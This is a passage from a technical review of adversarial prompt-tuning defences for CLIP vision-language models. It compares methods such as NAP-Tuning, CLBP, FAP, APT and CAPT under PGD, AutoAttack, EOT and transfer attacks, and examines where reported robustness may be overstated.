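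Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker who knows both encoders and the learned text prompt, but don't mention the refiners. An attack that bypassed the refiners would make NAP-Tuning look more robust than it is. Two results suggest this didn't happen. Black-box attacks, which have no access to the defended model, leave 68.0% and 64.1% of images correctly classified with ViT-B/32, far more than PGD does. Accuracy also falls almost to zero at large budgets, as it should when an attack works. The next table shows this drop for Flowers102, with accuracies that match the ViT-B/16 version.

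| Training budget | Clean (%) | Robust at 1/255 (%) | Robust at 2/255 (%) | Robust at 4/255 (%) | Robust at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 96.1 | 86.5 | 67.0 | 17.1 | 0.1 |
| 2/255 | 94.2 | 87.2 | 75.3 | 38.1 | 1.3 |
| 4/255 | 87.5 | 79.2 | 75.7 | 55.9 | 11.8 |

A larger training budget more than triples robust accuracy at 4/255 but lowers clean accuracy by 8.6 points. NAP-Tuning does best on Flowers102, so other datasets would probably start from much lower values.

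### Refiners without prompts, and prompts without refiners

When Zhang and colleagues trained the model without the refiners, training failed to converge. On ImageNet, clean accuracy was 4.6% and robust accuracy 1.9%, compared with 54.4% and 28.0% with two-layer refiners. On Flowers102, clean accuracy was 25.8% and robust accuracy 15.1%, compared with 96.1% and 86.6%.

These gaps overstate the refiners' contribution because they compare a working model with a failed run. Joint prompts can learn without refiners under other training settings. FAP, with the same ViT-B/16 backbone, reached 24.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet and 51.7% on Flowers102. In its main results, NAP-Tuning scored about 6 and 35 points higher, respectively. These differences are rough estimates of the refiners' contribution, since the two methods also differ in their loss and training attack. The ablation does show that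 the refiners make it possible to train this set of prompts against a five-step attack, which fails without them.

The prompts seem to matter little once the refiners are added. Robust accuracy on Flowers102 stayed between 85.2% and 86.7% as the number of prompt tokens varied from one to 16. Adding prompts to more layers usually helped, though the best results on ImageNet, SUN397 and Food101 came at an intermediate depth. If each added layer also brought a refiner, the depth test can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the refiners. None of these tests removes the prompt tokens while keeping the refiners, which would show how much the prompts still contribute.

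NAP-Tuning is at least as much an adapter method, which trains small networks inside a frozen model, as a prompt method. The preprint gives no parameter count, but by a rough estimate, the refiners in all twelve layers of both encoders have about 20 million weights if their hidden layers are as wide as the tokens, and about five million if they are a quarter as wide. By comparison, sixteen prompt tokens in every layer would add only about 0.25 million parameters, and the whole of FAP has 0.42 million. The extra computation is modest because even a full-width refiner has only about a sixth as many weights as the transformer layer that follows it.

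NAP-Tuning trains so many weights that it performs poorly with little data. With ViT-B/16 and one image per class, it averages 14.1% robust accuracy and 40.6% clean accuracy, about 25 points below the clean accuracy of undefended CLIP. With 16 images per class, it reaches 49.8% robust and 73.2% clean accuracy. All these results are for classes seen in training, so they don't show whether the refiners cause CLIP to forget other classes, as APT's much smaller text prompt does.

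### From text to image and back

CLBP leaves the insides of both encoders alone and puts its trained networks between them. It starts from the class vectors of the hand-written text "a photo of a {class}", $W^{(0)}$, which the paper calls the semantic anchor. One pass through the loop has three steps:

$$P^{(0)}=\Phi\left(W^{(0)}\right),\qquad \mathbf{z}^{(0)}=f_I\left(\mathbf{x}\mid P^{(0)}\right)$$

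$$\boldsymbol{\delta}=\Theta\left(\mathbf{z}^{(0)}\right),\qquad \mathbf{w}^{(1)}_c=f_T\left(\text{context shifted by }\boldsymbol{\delta},\ \text{class }c\right)$$

$$P^{(1)}=\Phi\left(W^{(1)}\right),\qquad \mathbf{z}^{(1)}=f_I\left(\mathbf{x}\mid P^{(1)}\right)$$

First, the network $\Phi$ turns the class vectors into prompt tokens for the image encoder $f_I$. These first tokens are the same for every image. Next, the network $\Theta$ turns the resulting image vector into a shift $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ of four learned context tokens in the text prompt, and the text encoder $f_T$ computes new class vectors $W^{(1)}$ for this image. Finally, $\Phi$ turns $W^{(1)}$ into new image tokens, and the image encoder runs again to produce $\mathbf{z}^{(1)}$. CLBP predicts the class by comparing $\mathbf{z}^{(1)}$ with $W^{(1)}$. By default, it runs this loop once.

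Training adjusts $\Phi$, $\Theta$ and the context tokens, using a two-step attack at 1/255. The loss combines cross-entropy on attacked images, a KL term that pulls the output on attacked images towards the output on clean ones, and a penalty whenever the true class leads the runner-up by less than a set margin. Adding the last two terms to cross-entropy raises robust accuracy on DTD from 53.55% to 57.57%, so they account for only a small part of CLBP's lead over other methods.

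CLBP does no training at test time. It makes 32 randomly altered copies of the image, called views, and runs the loop on each one. It then averages the 32 sets of scores, giving more weight to views whose image vectors closely resemble those of other views.

### The attack behind the 58% result

The main results come from a version of CLBP trained on ImageNet and tested on ten datasets. On ImageNet, its robust accuracy is 58.42%, compared with 22.33% for FAP. On OxfordPets, its robust accuracy is 81.68% and its clean accuracy is 85.04%, so only about one correct answer in 25 becomes wrong under attack. When CLBP trains on 16 images per class of each dataset, its robust accuracy averages 65.08%, compared with 34.61% for FAP. In the base-to-new test, its robust accuracy on new classes is 54.92%, compared with 21.86% for FAP.

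All these tests use a budget of 1/255. The cross-dataset test uses PGD with 10 steps, and the other two use 100. According to the paper, the attacker knows every part of the defence, and the attack's gradient passes through all of it, including both added networks, both encoders, the loop and the averaging of the views.

The views are random, so an attacker can tailor a perturbation to one set of 32 views, but the model may draw a different set when it classifies the image. Attackers usually address this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over several random draws at every step. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* includes an EOT test on two datasets. The table shows its results alongside the main results and those for FAP, all at 1/255.

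| Training data | Method and attack | Robust, DTD (%) | Robust, Caltech101 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 images per class | CLBP, main test (PGD-100) | 57.57 | 92.01 |
| 16 images per class | CLBP, PGD-100 with one draw per step | 22.93 | 68.64 |
| 16 images per class | CLBP, PGD-100 with four draws per step | 19.28 | 60.37 |
| 16 images per class | FAP, PGD-100 | 31.33 | 67.33 |
| ImageNet | CLBP, main test (ten-step PGD) | 38.95 | 86.94 |
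| ImageNet | CLBP, PGD-100 with one draw per step | 34.28 | 79.55 |
| ImageNet | CLBP, PGD-100 with four draws per step | 28.72 | 73.14 |
| ImageNet | FAP, ten-step PGD | 16.49 | 66.13 |

With 16 images per class, the four-draw attack cuts CLBP's robust accuracy by 38 points on DTD and 32 on Caltech101, which leaves it below FAP on both. Even the one-draw attack causes most of this drop. It takes 100 steps, like the main attack, so the main test must have handled the random views differently. Presumably the main attack used one fixed set of views, and the model then made its prediction from different ones.

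The version trained on ImageNet holds up better. With four draws, it still beats FAP by 12 points on DTD and 7 on Caltech101. However, FAP was attacked as a fixed, non-random model, and CLBP's accuracy was still falling between one draw and four. The paper reports no EOT test for ImageNet or OxfordPets, so the 58.42% and 81.68% can't yet be compared with FAP's results.

The paper concludes that misleading gradients do not explain CLBP's gain, because CLBP still outperforms R-TPT, another test-time defence, under the same EOT attack. But R-TPT also relies on multiple views, so this comparison is weak evidence of how CLBP compares with a defence that has no randomness.

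Two more of the paper's results suggest that the main attack was too weak. Running it from eight random starting points instead of one lowered robust accuracy by about 30 points on OxfordPets, to 54.9%, and by about 20 points on DTD, to 37.8%. If the first run had found nearly the worst perturbation, the other seven could not have lowered accuracy so much. CLBP's robust accuracy also fell surprisingly little as the perturbation budget grew. On OxfordPets, under two AutoAttack components, it fell only from 78.60% at 1/255 to 68.93% at 4/255. NAP-Tuning, also trained at 1/255, fell from 86.5% to 17.1% over the same range on Flowers102.

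### Views, prompts and the loop

The ablation on 16 images per class shows where the apparent robustness comes from. It uses the main PGD-100 test, so the absolute values are too high, but the differences between rows are still informative.

| Version | Clean, Caltech101 (%) | Robust, Caltech101 (%) | Clean, DTD (%) | Robust, DTD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor or added networks | 90.99 | 84.46 | 42.44 | 35.58 |
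| Text-to-image network only | 92.66 | 88.64 | 46.04 | 39.78 |
| Image-to-text network only | 94.24 | 90.43 | 54.61 | 50.18 |
| Both networks, no anchor | 81.22 | 75.42 | 60.46 | 55.73 |
| Anchor and both networks, no loop | 94.52 | 91.16 | 61.46 | 56.68 |
| Full CLBP | 95.70 | 92.01 | 62.88 | 57.57 |

The version in the first row has none of CLBP's own parts, and its clean accuracy on DTD is close to that of undefended CLIP. Yet its robust accuracy is 84.46% on Caltech101 and 35.58% on DTD, compared with 14.67% and 2.98% for undefended CLIP under ten-step PGD. The gain probably comes from averaging over views, which this version seems to keep. A separate test on DTD at 4/255 supports this. The full model's robust accuracy there is 10.26% with one view, 19.44% with two and 47.21% with four, and adding more views makes almost no difference. MTA, an older method that combines views without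 learning a prompt, reaches 27.4% at 4/255 with ViT-B/16, on eight datasets where plain CLIP scores zero.

CLBP's prompts and networks add 22 points of robust accuracy on DTD, but also 20 points of clean accuracy, so most of the robust gain is ordinary few-shot learning of textures. On Caltech101, where CLIP already recognizes the classes, they add 7.5 points of robust accuracy. The image-to-text network contributes more than the text-to-image network on both datasets. The ablation doesn't show how much of the image-to-text network's effect depends on the individual image and how much a fixed learned text prompt would have achieved.

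The loop adds less than one point because sending the new class vectors back to the image encoder changes almost nothing. On DTD, the image vector from the first pass differs from its final value by only about two millionths of its length, while accuracy rises from 38.5% to 54.5% after one update, so practically all the improvement must come from the new class vectors.

The paper also proves a bound on the loop's stability. If $q$ measures how strongly one pass amplifies a change in the image vector, and $L_x$ how sensitive the prompted image encoder is to a change in the pixels, then

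$$\left\|\mathbf{z}^{\star}(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\delta}_x)-\mathbf{z}^{\star}(\mathbf{x})\right\|\le\frac{L_x}{1-q}\,\|\boldsymbol{\delta}_x\|$$

where $\boldsymbol{\delta}_x$ is the attack and $\mathbf{z}^{\star}$ the image vector after many passes. The measured $q$ is about 0.0001, so the bound is practically $L_x\|\boldsymbol{\delta}_x\|$. The loop doesn't make the attack worse, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to make the attack weaker, because $L_x$ can be as large as it is in undefended CLIP.

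### What the loop costs at test time

On DTD, CLBP takes 0.227 seconds per image with 32 views on an H100 GPU. With eight views, it takes 0.092 seconds and is about equally robust. Running the loop three times instead of once takes 0.637 seconds and adds 0.7 points. The paper gives no parameter count for the added networks.

CLBP's time per image will grow with the number of classes, because it computes new class vectors for each of the image's 32 views. That requires encoding 1,504 text descriptions per image for the 47 classes of DTD, and 32,000 for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. CLBP also runs the image encoder twice per view, or 64 times per image. FAP runs it once and can store its class vectors.

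## How much robustness survives stronger attacks

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because PGD may not find the most damaging perturbation. The closed-loop method's robust accuracy fell by more than 30 points on two datasets once the attack accounted for the method's random views. For the other prompts, measured robust accuracy depends on whether the attack's gradient passes through the prompt and how well the attack searches within its budget.

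### An attack that ignores the prompt

A prompt changes the function a model computes, so it also changes the gradient an attacker needs. If $f(\mathbf{x})$ is the frozen model and $f(\mathbf{x};P)$ is the same model with its prompt, the attack should follow $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\mathcal{L}(f(\mathbf{x};P),y)$. An attack that follows $\nabla_{\mathbf{x}}\mathcal{L}(f(\mathbf{x}),y)$ targets the model without its prompt, and its perturbations may do little harm to the prompted model.

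In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) measured the difference on vision transformers without a text encoder. They trained prompt tokens and a new classifier for CIFAR-10 with two standard methods, adversarial training and TRADES. The training attacks used the gradient of the frozen model without its prompt. The table shows accuracy under attacks that ignore the prompt and under one that includes it.

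| Prompt tokens | Training method | Clean (%) | One step, prompt ignored (%) | Ten steps, prompt ignored (%) | Ten steps, prompt included (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | Adversarial training | 93.21 | 78.92 | 87.62 | 1.15 |
| Every layer | Adversarial training | 94.84 | 82.49 | 90.30 | 3.04 |
| Input only | TRADES | 89.79 | 79.65 | 84.87 | 1.01 |
| Every layer | TRADES | 92.64 | 85.93 | 89.65 | 3.17 |

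Eskandar and colleagues call this gradient obfuscation, the usual term for defences that look robust because their gradients mislead the attacker. They note that one attack step did more damage than ten, a common warning sign. But the gradient through the prompted model guides attacks well, since ten steps along it destroy nearly all the accuracy. The attacks that ignored the prompt were in effect transfer attacks, computed on one model and used on another. One-step perturbations often transfer better because they fit the first model less closely.

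Two black-box attacks support this reading. RayS, which uses only the model's predicted class and no gradients, cut accuracy to 5.06% for adversarial training and 11.71% for TRADES. AdaEA, a transfer attack that builds its perturbations on other models, left both above 66%. The prompts that Eskandar and colleagues later trained correctly scored lower under AdaEA, at 58.21% and 52.06%, so ranking defences by a transfer attack can put them in the wrong order.

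Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem because their attacks pass through the learned image and text prompts in both training and testing. The threat model for AdvPT, an early CLIP defence and the text-only predecessor of NAP-Tuning, gave the attacker access to the image encoder but not the learned text. When Zhang and colleagues retested AdvPT with an attacker who had access to both, it classified 4.4% of attacked images correctly with ViT-B/16, fewer than undefended CLIP (6.0%).

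### Training through the prompt

Eskandar and colleagues' remedy is to compute every training attack through the current prompt. Their method is also called ADAPT, but it is unrelated to the method with decoy prompts. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{CE}(f(\mathbf{x};P),y)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is either the cross-entropy on the attacked image or the KL divergence between the outputs for the attacked and clean images. The KL version has nearly the same form as the losses of FAP and CAPT. The next table compares both versions with fine-tuning the whole model on CIFAR-10, using attacks that include the prompt.

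| Method | Trained parameters | Clean (%) | Ten-step PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, cross-entropy version | 0.82 million | 79.05 | 38.27 | 19.90 |
| Prompt, KL version | 0.82 million | 68.43 | 40.21 | 18.05 |
| Full fine-tuning with TRADES | 86 million | 84.02 | 54.19 | 36.48 |

The paper's main result is about 40% robust accuracy from tuning about 1% of the parameters, but AutoAttack cuts that accuracy in half. On CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, an older training method, MART, was more accurate than the paper's method under AutoAttack but had much lower clean accuracy. MART's accuracy was also higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, which shouldn't happen if AutoAttack is the stronger attack, so these figures may be unreliable.

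The method trains the patch embedding, the layer that turns image patches into vectors, along with the prompt, and some of the robustness comes from training that layer. Freezing it lowers the cross-entropy version's robust accuracy under PGD from 38.27% to 26.75%.

Zhou and colleagues' depth test added tokens whenever it added layers. Eskandar and colleagues controlled for this by keeping the total at 96 tokens and spreading them over more layers. Robust accuracy was 18.34% with all the tokens in the first layer, 24.83% with 24 in each of four layers and 25.17% with eight in each of twelve. Depth therefore raises robust accuracy even without extra parameters. But the gain in this experiment came from higher clean accuracy, which rose from 27.33% to 40.24%, while the share of correct answers that survived the attack fell slightly, from 67% to 63%.

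### Two attacks from AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Zhou and colleagues used two of them, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR. Both are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. They start with large steps, and when progress stalls they halve the step size and continue from the best perturbation found so far.

APGD-CE maximises the cross-entropy. The gradient of that loss almost vanishes when a model is very confident, and rounding errors can then throw the attack off. CLIP's low temperature makes such confidence common. APGD-DLR instead maximises the difference of logits ratio:

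$$\mathrm{DLR}(\mathbf{x},y)=-\frac{s_y-\max_{i\ne y}s_i}{s_{(1)}-s_{(3)}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of class $i$, and $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The ratio is positive when a wrong class scores higher than the true one. Dividing every score by the temperature leaves the ratio unchanged, so CLIP's confidence no longer affects it.

Zhou and colleagues say they use only these two attacks because adversarial prompt tuning doesn't rely on obfuscated gradients, but they don't test this. Square, one of the two attacks they left out, would test it directly because it uses only the model's outputs.

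The results come from the cross-dataset test, with ImageNet included in the averages. The last two columns are recalculated without EuroSAT.

| Design | 1/255 (%) | 2/255 (%) | 4/255 (%) | 1/255, no EuroSAT (%) | 4/255, no EuroSAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvVP | 12.52 | 5.46 | 1.99 | 13.58 | 2.12 |
| AdvVLP | 16.98 | 13.95 | 9.43 | 18.19 | 10.34 |
| AdvMaPLe | 17.40 | 14.27 | 9.56 | 18.76 | 10.48 |
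| FAP | 17.41 | 14.45 | 10.23 | 19.04 | 11.24 |
| AdvVLP with FAP's loss | 17.77 | 15.07 | 10.71 | 18.28 | 10.88 |

The joint designs keep their lead over AdvVP at every budget. At 4/255, AdvVP is practically useless, while the joint designs still classify about one attacked image in ten correctly. The paper doesn't make clear whether the prompts were trained separately for each budget, as they were in another experiment with PGD, so the joint designs may decline slowly partly because they were trained against larger perturbations.

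At 1/255, however, the joint designs' lead over AdvVP on ImageNet shrinks from nine or ten points under PGD-100 to two or three under the APGD attacks, because the joint designs lose about nine points when the attack changes and AdvVP loses about two.

The differences among the joint designs nearly disappear. At 1/255, all four averages are within 0.8 points of each other, and FAP is only 0.01 points ahead of AdvMaPLe. The results table gives no standard deviations, but differences this small could easily come from the choice of random seed.

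### How EuroSAT decides the ranking

AdvVLP with FAP's loss has the highest average at all three budgets, but only because of EuroSAT, where it scores 12.70% at 1/255 and FAP scores 1.17%. Without EuroSAT, FAP has the higher average at all three budgets (19.04% to 18.28% at 1/255).

The EuroSAT difference is weak evidence of robustness. Even on clean EuroSAT images, FAP trained on ImageNet reaches only 15.30%, and guessing would give about 10%. As the attack budget quadruples, the accuracy of AdvVLP with FAP's loss falls only from 12.70% to 11.23% and then 9.07%. A model that gives nearly the same answer for every satellite image would produce this pattern.

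Caltech101, by contrast, raises every average without changing the order much. It accounts for about a third of FAP's total at 1/255 and 43% at 4/255. Without it, FAP averages 6.4% at 4/255.

### AutoAttack in later papers

Zhang and colleagues ran AutoAttack on NAP-Tuning and Adversarial Prompt Distillation (APD), both with joint prompts, and on several older designs, using ViT-B/16 at 1/255. The table gives averages over the eleven datasets, with the last column again recalculated.

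| Method | PGD-100 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | AutoAttack, no EuroSAT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep image tokens only | 21.0 | 16.4 | 17.8 |
| Independent joint prompt | 20.5 | 16.6 | 17.4 |
| Coupled joint prompt | 19.0 | 10.7 | 11.4 |
| FAP | 37.8 | 16.1 | 17.5 |
| APD | 40.7 | 13.6 | 14.6 |
| NAP-Tuning | 49.9 | 48.9 | 49.3 |

Under AutoAttack, image tokens alone do as well as any joint prompt that lacks refiners. These tokens are in many layers, so the result strengthens the suspicion that AdvVP trails the joint designs partly because its prompt is shallow. The evidence is not conclusive, because Zhang and colleagues' recipe may be a poor fit for prompts without refiners.

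FAP and APD lose more than half their robust accuracy when AutoAttack replaces PGD. On StanfordCars, FAP drops from 33.0% to 3.7% and APD from 48.7% to 4.0%. The size of the drop on ViT-B/32 is less certain, because one version of the NAP-Tuning paper reports FAP's average accuracy under AutoAttack as 2.3% and another reports it as 12.7%.

Results also differ on whether FAP or APD is more robust. Luo and colleagues report that APD beats FAP by 3.42 points under AutoAttack on ViT-B/16 and does better on ten of the eleven datasets. Zhang and colleagues find APD 2.5 points behind FAP. The two papers share three authors, so unfamiliarity with the method is probably not the reason. Differences in training or attack settings could explain the reversal.

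A coarse PGD test may explain why AutoAttack does so much more damage. Luo and colleagues used 100 steps, each as large as the budget, so an attack that starts from the clean image can only leave a pixel value unchanged or move it to one of the two limits. APGD can also reach values in between, as can the smaller-step attack that Yang and colleagues used.

Luo and colleagues ran AutoAttack only on ViT-B/16, so their PGD results for the larger ViT-L/14 need particular caution. On ViT-L/14, their joint baseline without a teacher scores 69.19% under PGD and 72.71% under a transfer attack. PGD has full access to the model, so it should lower the score much more than a transfer attack does, as it does on ViT-B/16, where the scores are 43.78% and 59.55%. Even a text-only prompt, which leaves the image encoder unchanged, scores 38.03% under PGD on ViT-L/14, compared with 3.86% on ViT-B/16. The larger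 encoder may be more robust, but a PGD attack that works poorly on it would produce the same pattern.

### Black-box attacks, larger budgets and altered text

Zhou and colleagues did not run black-box attacks, but Luo and colleagues used TI-FGSM, a transfer attack designed to depend less on the exact position of image features. With a perturbation size of 1/255 on ViT-B/16, accuracy was 60.29% with image tokens alone, 59.55% with a joint prompt, 59.88% with FAP and 63.76% with APD. Adding text tokens improved accuracy in this test only when the training also used a teacher.

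Zhang and colleagues used another transfer attack, M-Attack, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Undefended ViT-B/16 CLIP still classified 25.4% of images correctly, although PGD cut its accuracy to 6.0% with a budget of only 1/255. High accuracy under a transfer attack like this is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

Zhou et al. test attack budgets only up to 4/255, half the budget Chen et al. used for pixel prompts on CIFAR-10. Larger budgets are harder for a lightweight defence to withstand, and Zhou et al. and Luo et al. both suggest that prompts would need more training data to do so.

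All these attacks change only the image, which is reasonable for classification, where the defender writes the class names. In an image search, users write the text, so an attacker could alter the wording as well as the pixels. Luo and colleagues mention Co-Attack, which perturbs both inputs together, but they tested their prompts only against altered images.

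## Does prompting both encoders beat prompting the text alone?

The case for prompting both encoders starts from the limit on text prompts, which can move the borders between classes but not the image vectors. Suppose an attacker can move any image vector by up to a distance $r$. Take a cat picture with vector $\mathbf{z}_a$ and a dog picture with vector $\mathbf{z}_b$. If

$$\|\mathbf{z}_a-\mathbf{z}_b\|<2r$$

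the attacker can push both vectors to the point halfway between them. A classifier that works from this vector alone must give it a single label, so it gets at least one of the two pictures wrong, wherever the border runs. In a real encoder, attacks move vectors further in some directions than in others, but the argument only needs the two reachable regions to overlap.

Only prompts in the image encoder can shrink $r$ or push the two vectors apart, so a text prompt should help plain CLIP very little. On an encoder that adversarial fine-tuning has already made robust, $r$ is smaller, so a text prompt should do much better and image prompts should add less.

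### Text prompts on plain CLIP

Zhou and colleagues' text-only baseline, AdvTP, tests the first prediction. They trained it with the TeCoA loss, as they did AdvVP, AdvVLP and AdvMaPLe. The table gives averages over the eleven datasets at 1/255, with clean accuracy first, then robust accuracy under PGD-100.

| Design | Prompted encoders | 1 image per class (%) | 16 images per class (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
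| Undefended CLIP | None | 61.91 / 4.26 | 61.91 / 4.26 |
| AdvTP | Text | 52.02 / 3.75 | 60.73 / 6.42 |
| AdvVP | Image | 32.81 / 14.04 | 33.59 / 14.28 |
| AdvVLP | Both, independent | 28.47 / 9.01 | 58.62 / 30.84 |
| AdvMaPLe | Both, coupled | 28.22 / 8.58 | 64.24 / 32.98 |
| FAP | Both, coupled | 35.42 / 7.88 | 65.32 / 34.61 |

With 16 images per class, the text prompt (AdvTP) adds about two points to CLIP's robust accuracy, while the independent joint prompt (AdvVLP) adds almost 27. Under attack, 7% of undefended CLIP's correct answers stay correct, compared with 11% for AdvTP and 53% for AdvVLP.

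On some datasets, the text prompt does more harm than good. On ImageNet, it lowers clean accuracy from 62.10% to 52.63% and raises robust accuracy only from 1.57% to 2.07%. On Food101, it lowers both clean accuracy, from 80.50% to 62.50%, and robust accuracy, from 5.03% to 2.63%. This is probably because training fits the class vectors to attacked images, whose vectors poorly predict where those of clean images lie.

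AdvTP's average clean accuracy is only 4.6 points below FAP's, and EuroSAT accounts for almost all of the gap. AdvTP classifies 33.40% of clean EuroSAT images correctly, compared with 81.70% for FAP. On the other ten datasets, AdvTP averages 63.5% and FAP 63.7%. Zhou and colleagues attribute AdvTP's clean accuracy to the text prompt's ability to capture semantic information. A simpler explanation is that a text prompt doesn't change the vectors CLIP originally learned to produce for clean images.

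AdvVP's failed runs distort its average, so it is fairer to compare it with AdvTP on the datasets where AdvVP trained reliably. On these datasets (ImageNet, Caltech101, Flowers102 and SUN397), with 16 images per class, AdvVP averages 26.3% robust accuracy and AdvTP averages 11.2%. So on plain CLIP, even a crude image prompt protects better than a text prompt.

With one image per class, AdvVP is also more robust than the joint designs. About 70% of its lead over FAP comes from Flowers102 and OxfordPets, which then have only 102 and 37 training images. FAP barely learned the task on Flowers102, where its clean accuracy was 10.40%. FAP leads by about four points on each of the three datasets with the most classes, ImageNet, SUN397 and StanfordCars, although AdvVP failed completely on StanfordCars. The joint designs seem to need a minimum total number of training images, which datasets with many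 classes provide even at one image per class.

### Text prompts on a robust backbone

Li and colleagues' text-only method, APT (Adversarial Prompt Tuning), is similar in design to AdvTP but starts from a TeCoA encoder. Its shared-context version uses the same prompt vectors for every class. The class-specific version trains a separate set for each class, which takes 8.2 million values on ImageNet and leaves classes outside the training data without a prompt.

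Yang and colleagues compared APT with CAPT, their joint method, using the same backbones and training images. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy, for shared-context APT and CAPT with 16 images per class.

| Dataset | APT, 1/255 (%) | CAPT, 1/255 (%) | APT, 4/255 (%) | CAPT, 4/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 58.02 / 40.83 | 64.34 / 38.93 | 40.78 / 12.17 | 60.98 / 21.73 |
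| Caltech101 | 92.66 / 85.40 | 94.12 / 84.34 | 86.37 / 56.52 | 92.54 / 73.43 |
| OxfordPets | 83.05 / 65.55 | 84.85 / 61.16 | 67.77 / 20.29 | 79.99 / 40.94 |
| StanfordCars | 60.23 / 36.87 | 77.02 / 51.37 | 32.98 / 7.82 | 74.59 / 26.17 |
| Food101 | 55.66 / 33.73 | 66.94 / 38.52 | 30.56 / 7.94 | 62.01 / 21.97 |
| FGVCAircraft | 28.47 / 15.39 | 42.57 / 27.18 | 17.68 / 5.73 | 40.35 / 19.14 |
| Average of all 11 | 66.5 / 49.0 | 72.9 / 52.7 | 51.1 / 20.2 | 69.1 / 38.2 |

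At 1/255, the text prompt is more robust on ImageNet, Caltech101 and OxfordPets, and the joint prompt is more robust on the other three. CAPT's average lead of 3.7 points comes from classifying more clean images correctly. With APT, 74% of the answers that are correct on clean images stay correct under attack, compared with 72% with CAPT.

At 4/255, CAPT leads on every dataset in the table, by 18 points on average. It also keeps 55% of its correct answers under attack, compared with 40% for APT. But Yang and colleagues attacked both methods only with PGD, and some joint prompts on plain CLIP lose more than half their robust accuracy when attacked with AutoAttack instead.

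With one training image per class and a perturbation of 1/255, APT averages 35.1% robust accuracy and CAPT 32.6%. Hand-written text scores 32.1%, so training CAPT's joint prompt adds only 0.5 points. On OxfordPets, CAPT lowers robust accuracy from the 58.63% of hand-written text to 41.53%, while APT raises it to 61.41%. At 4/255, CAPT leads APT even with one image per class, 18.8% to 11.4%.

The next table compares these results with those for plain CLIP. The second column shows how robust the encoder is before any prompt tuning, measured as the share of correct answers that stay correct under attack when the text prompts are hand-written.

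| Encoder and budget | Survival before tuning (%) | Text-only, robust (%) | Joint, robust (%) | Joint lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP, 1/255 (AdvTP, FAP) | 7 | 6.4 | 34.6 | 28.2 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 (APT, CAPT) | 31 | 20.2 | 38.2 | 18.0 |
| TeCoA, 1/255 (APT, CAPT) | 71 | 49.0 | 52.7 | 3.7 |

In three cases from two papers, a joint prompt adds less when the encoder is already more robust, as expected from the geometric argument. Three cases are too few to establish the relationship firmly, and part of the decline is unavoidable because there is less room for improvement when most correct answers already survive the attack.

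### How far redrawn borders can go

Yang and colleagues also tested Partial Adversarial Fine-Tuning (PAFT), which discards the text encoder and uses attacked images to train a linear layer on top of the frozen image encoder. The layer can set class boundaries using vectors that the text encoder couldn't produce, but like APT it can't change the image vectors. If the wording of the prompt were limiting APT, PAFT should do clearly better with enough data.

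Prompting both encoders does not beat prompting the text alone. With the full training sets (100 images per class for ImageNet), PAFT averages 56.9% robust accuracy at 1/255, and class-specific APT averages 57.1%. At 4/255, they average 27.5% and 27.0%. PAFT would probably have scored up to a percentage point higher with longer training on ImageNet, where it did worse with 100 images per class than with 16. But two very different ways of setting class boundaries give nearly the same accuracy, which suggests that the frozen image features limit how robust either method can be.

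With the same data, CAPT reaches 60.1% at a budget of 1/255, only slightly above this apparent limit, and 45.2% at 4/255, far above it. This supports the joint design more strongly than CAPT's lead over APT does by itself, because it also weakens the objection that APT had too few parameters.

The pixel prompt in the same comparison averages only 33.6% at 1/255 with 16 images per class, 15 points below APT. On plain CLIP, the image prompt was the more robust of the two, so a robust encoder reverses the order. This fits the second prediction, but the pixel prompt was a poor representative of image prompts because it was a border 52 pixels wide and, as Yang and colleagues describe it, its training attack was independent of the prompt. Eskandar and colleagues' results suggest that such training gives little real robustness.

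Zhao, Zhu and colleagues tried to get more out of the text side with AMPT, which they introduced in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models via Adversarial Mixture Prompt Tuning* (2025). It trains several text prompts, usually eight, and a small network called a router that combines them. The router takes the vector of the attacked image $\mathbf{x}'$ and gives each prompt $k$ a weight $w_k$. The class vector for class $j$ is then a weighted average:

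$$\mathbf{t}_j(\mathbf{x}')=\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k(\mathbf{x}')\,\mathbf{t}_j^{k}$$

The class vectors now depend on the image, so the borders can curve. But the router still computes its weights from the image vector that the attack has moved. If an attacker can push a cat image and a dog image to the same vector, the router gives both the same weights, and the overlap argument still applies.

The gains are therefore small. The table shows averages over the eleven datasets on a TeCoA backbone at 4/255. The attacker here has access to the learned text, unlike in AdvPT's original tests.

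| Text prompt | 16 images, clean (%) | 16 images, PGD (%) | 16 images, AutoAttack (%) | All data, PGD (%) | All data, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 33.07 | 10.40 | 9.50 | 10.40 | 9.50 |
| AdvPT | 52.96 | 13.13 | 11.40 | 15.30 | 13.56 |
| APT, shared context | 51.06 | 20.26 | 15.67 | 23.69 | 19.58 |
| AMPT, shared context | 51.84 | 20.94 | 16.54 | 25.85 | 21.16 |

With 16 images per class, AMPT adds 0.7 points to APT's robust accuracy under PGD and 0.9 under AutoAttack. With all the data, it adds 2.2 points under PGD, but more than half of this gain comes from EuroSAT, where APT's result looks wrong. APT scores 24.51% there under PGD and 29.79% under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. Yang and colleagues report an average of 24.8% for the same version of APT, only about one point below AMPT's.

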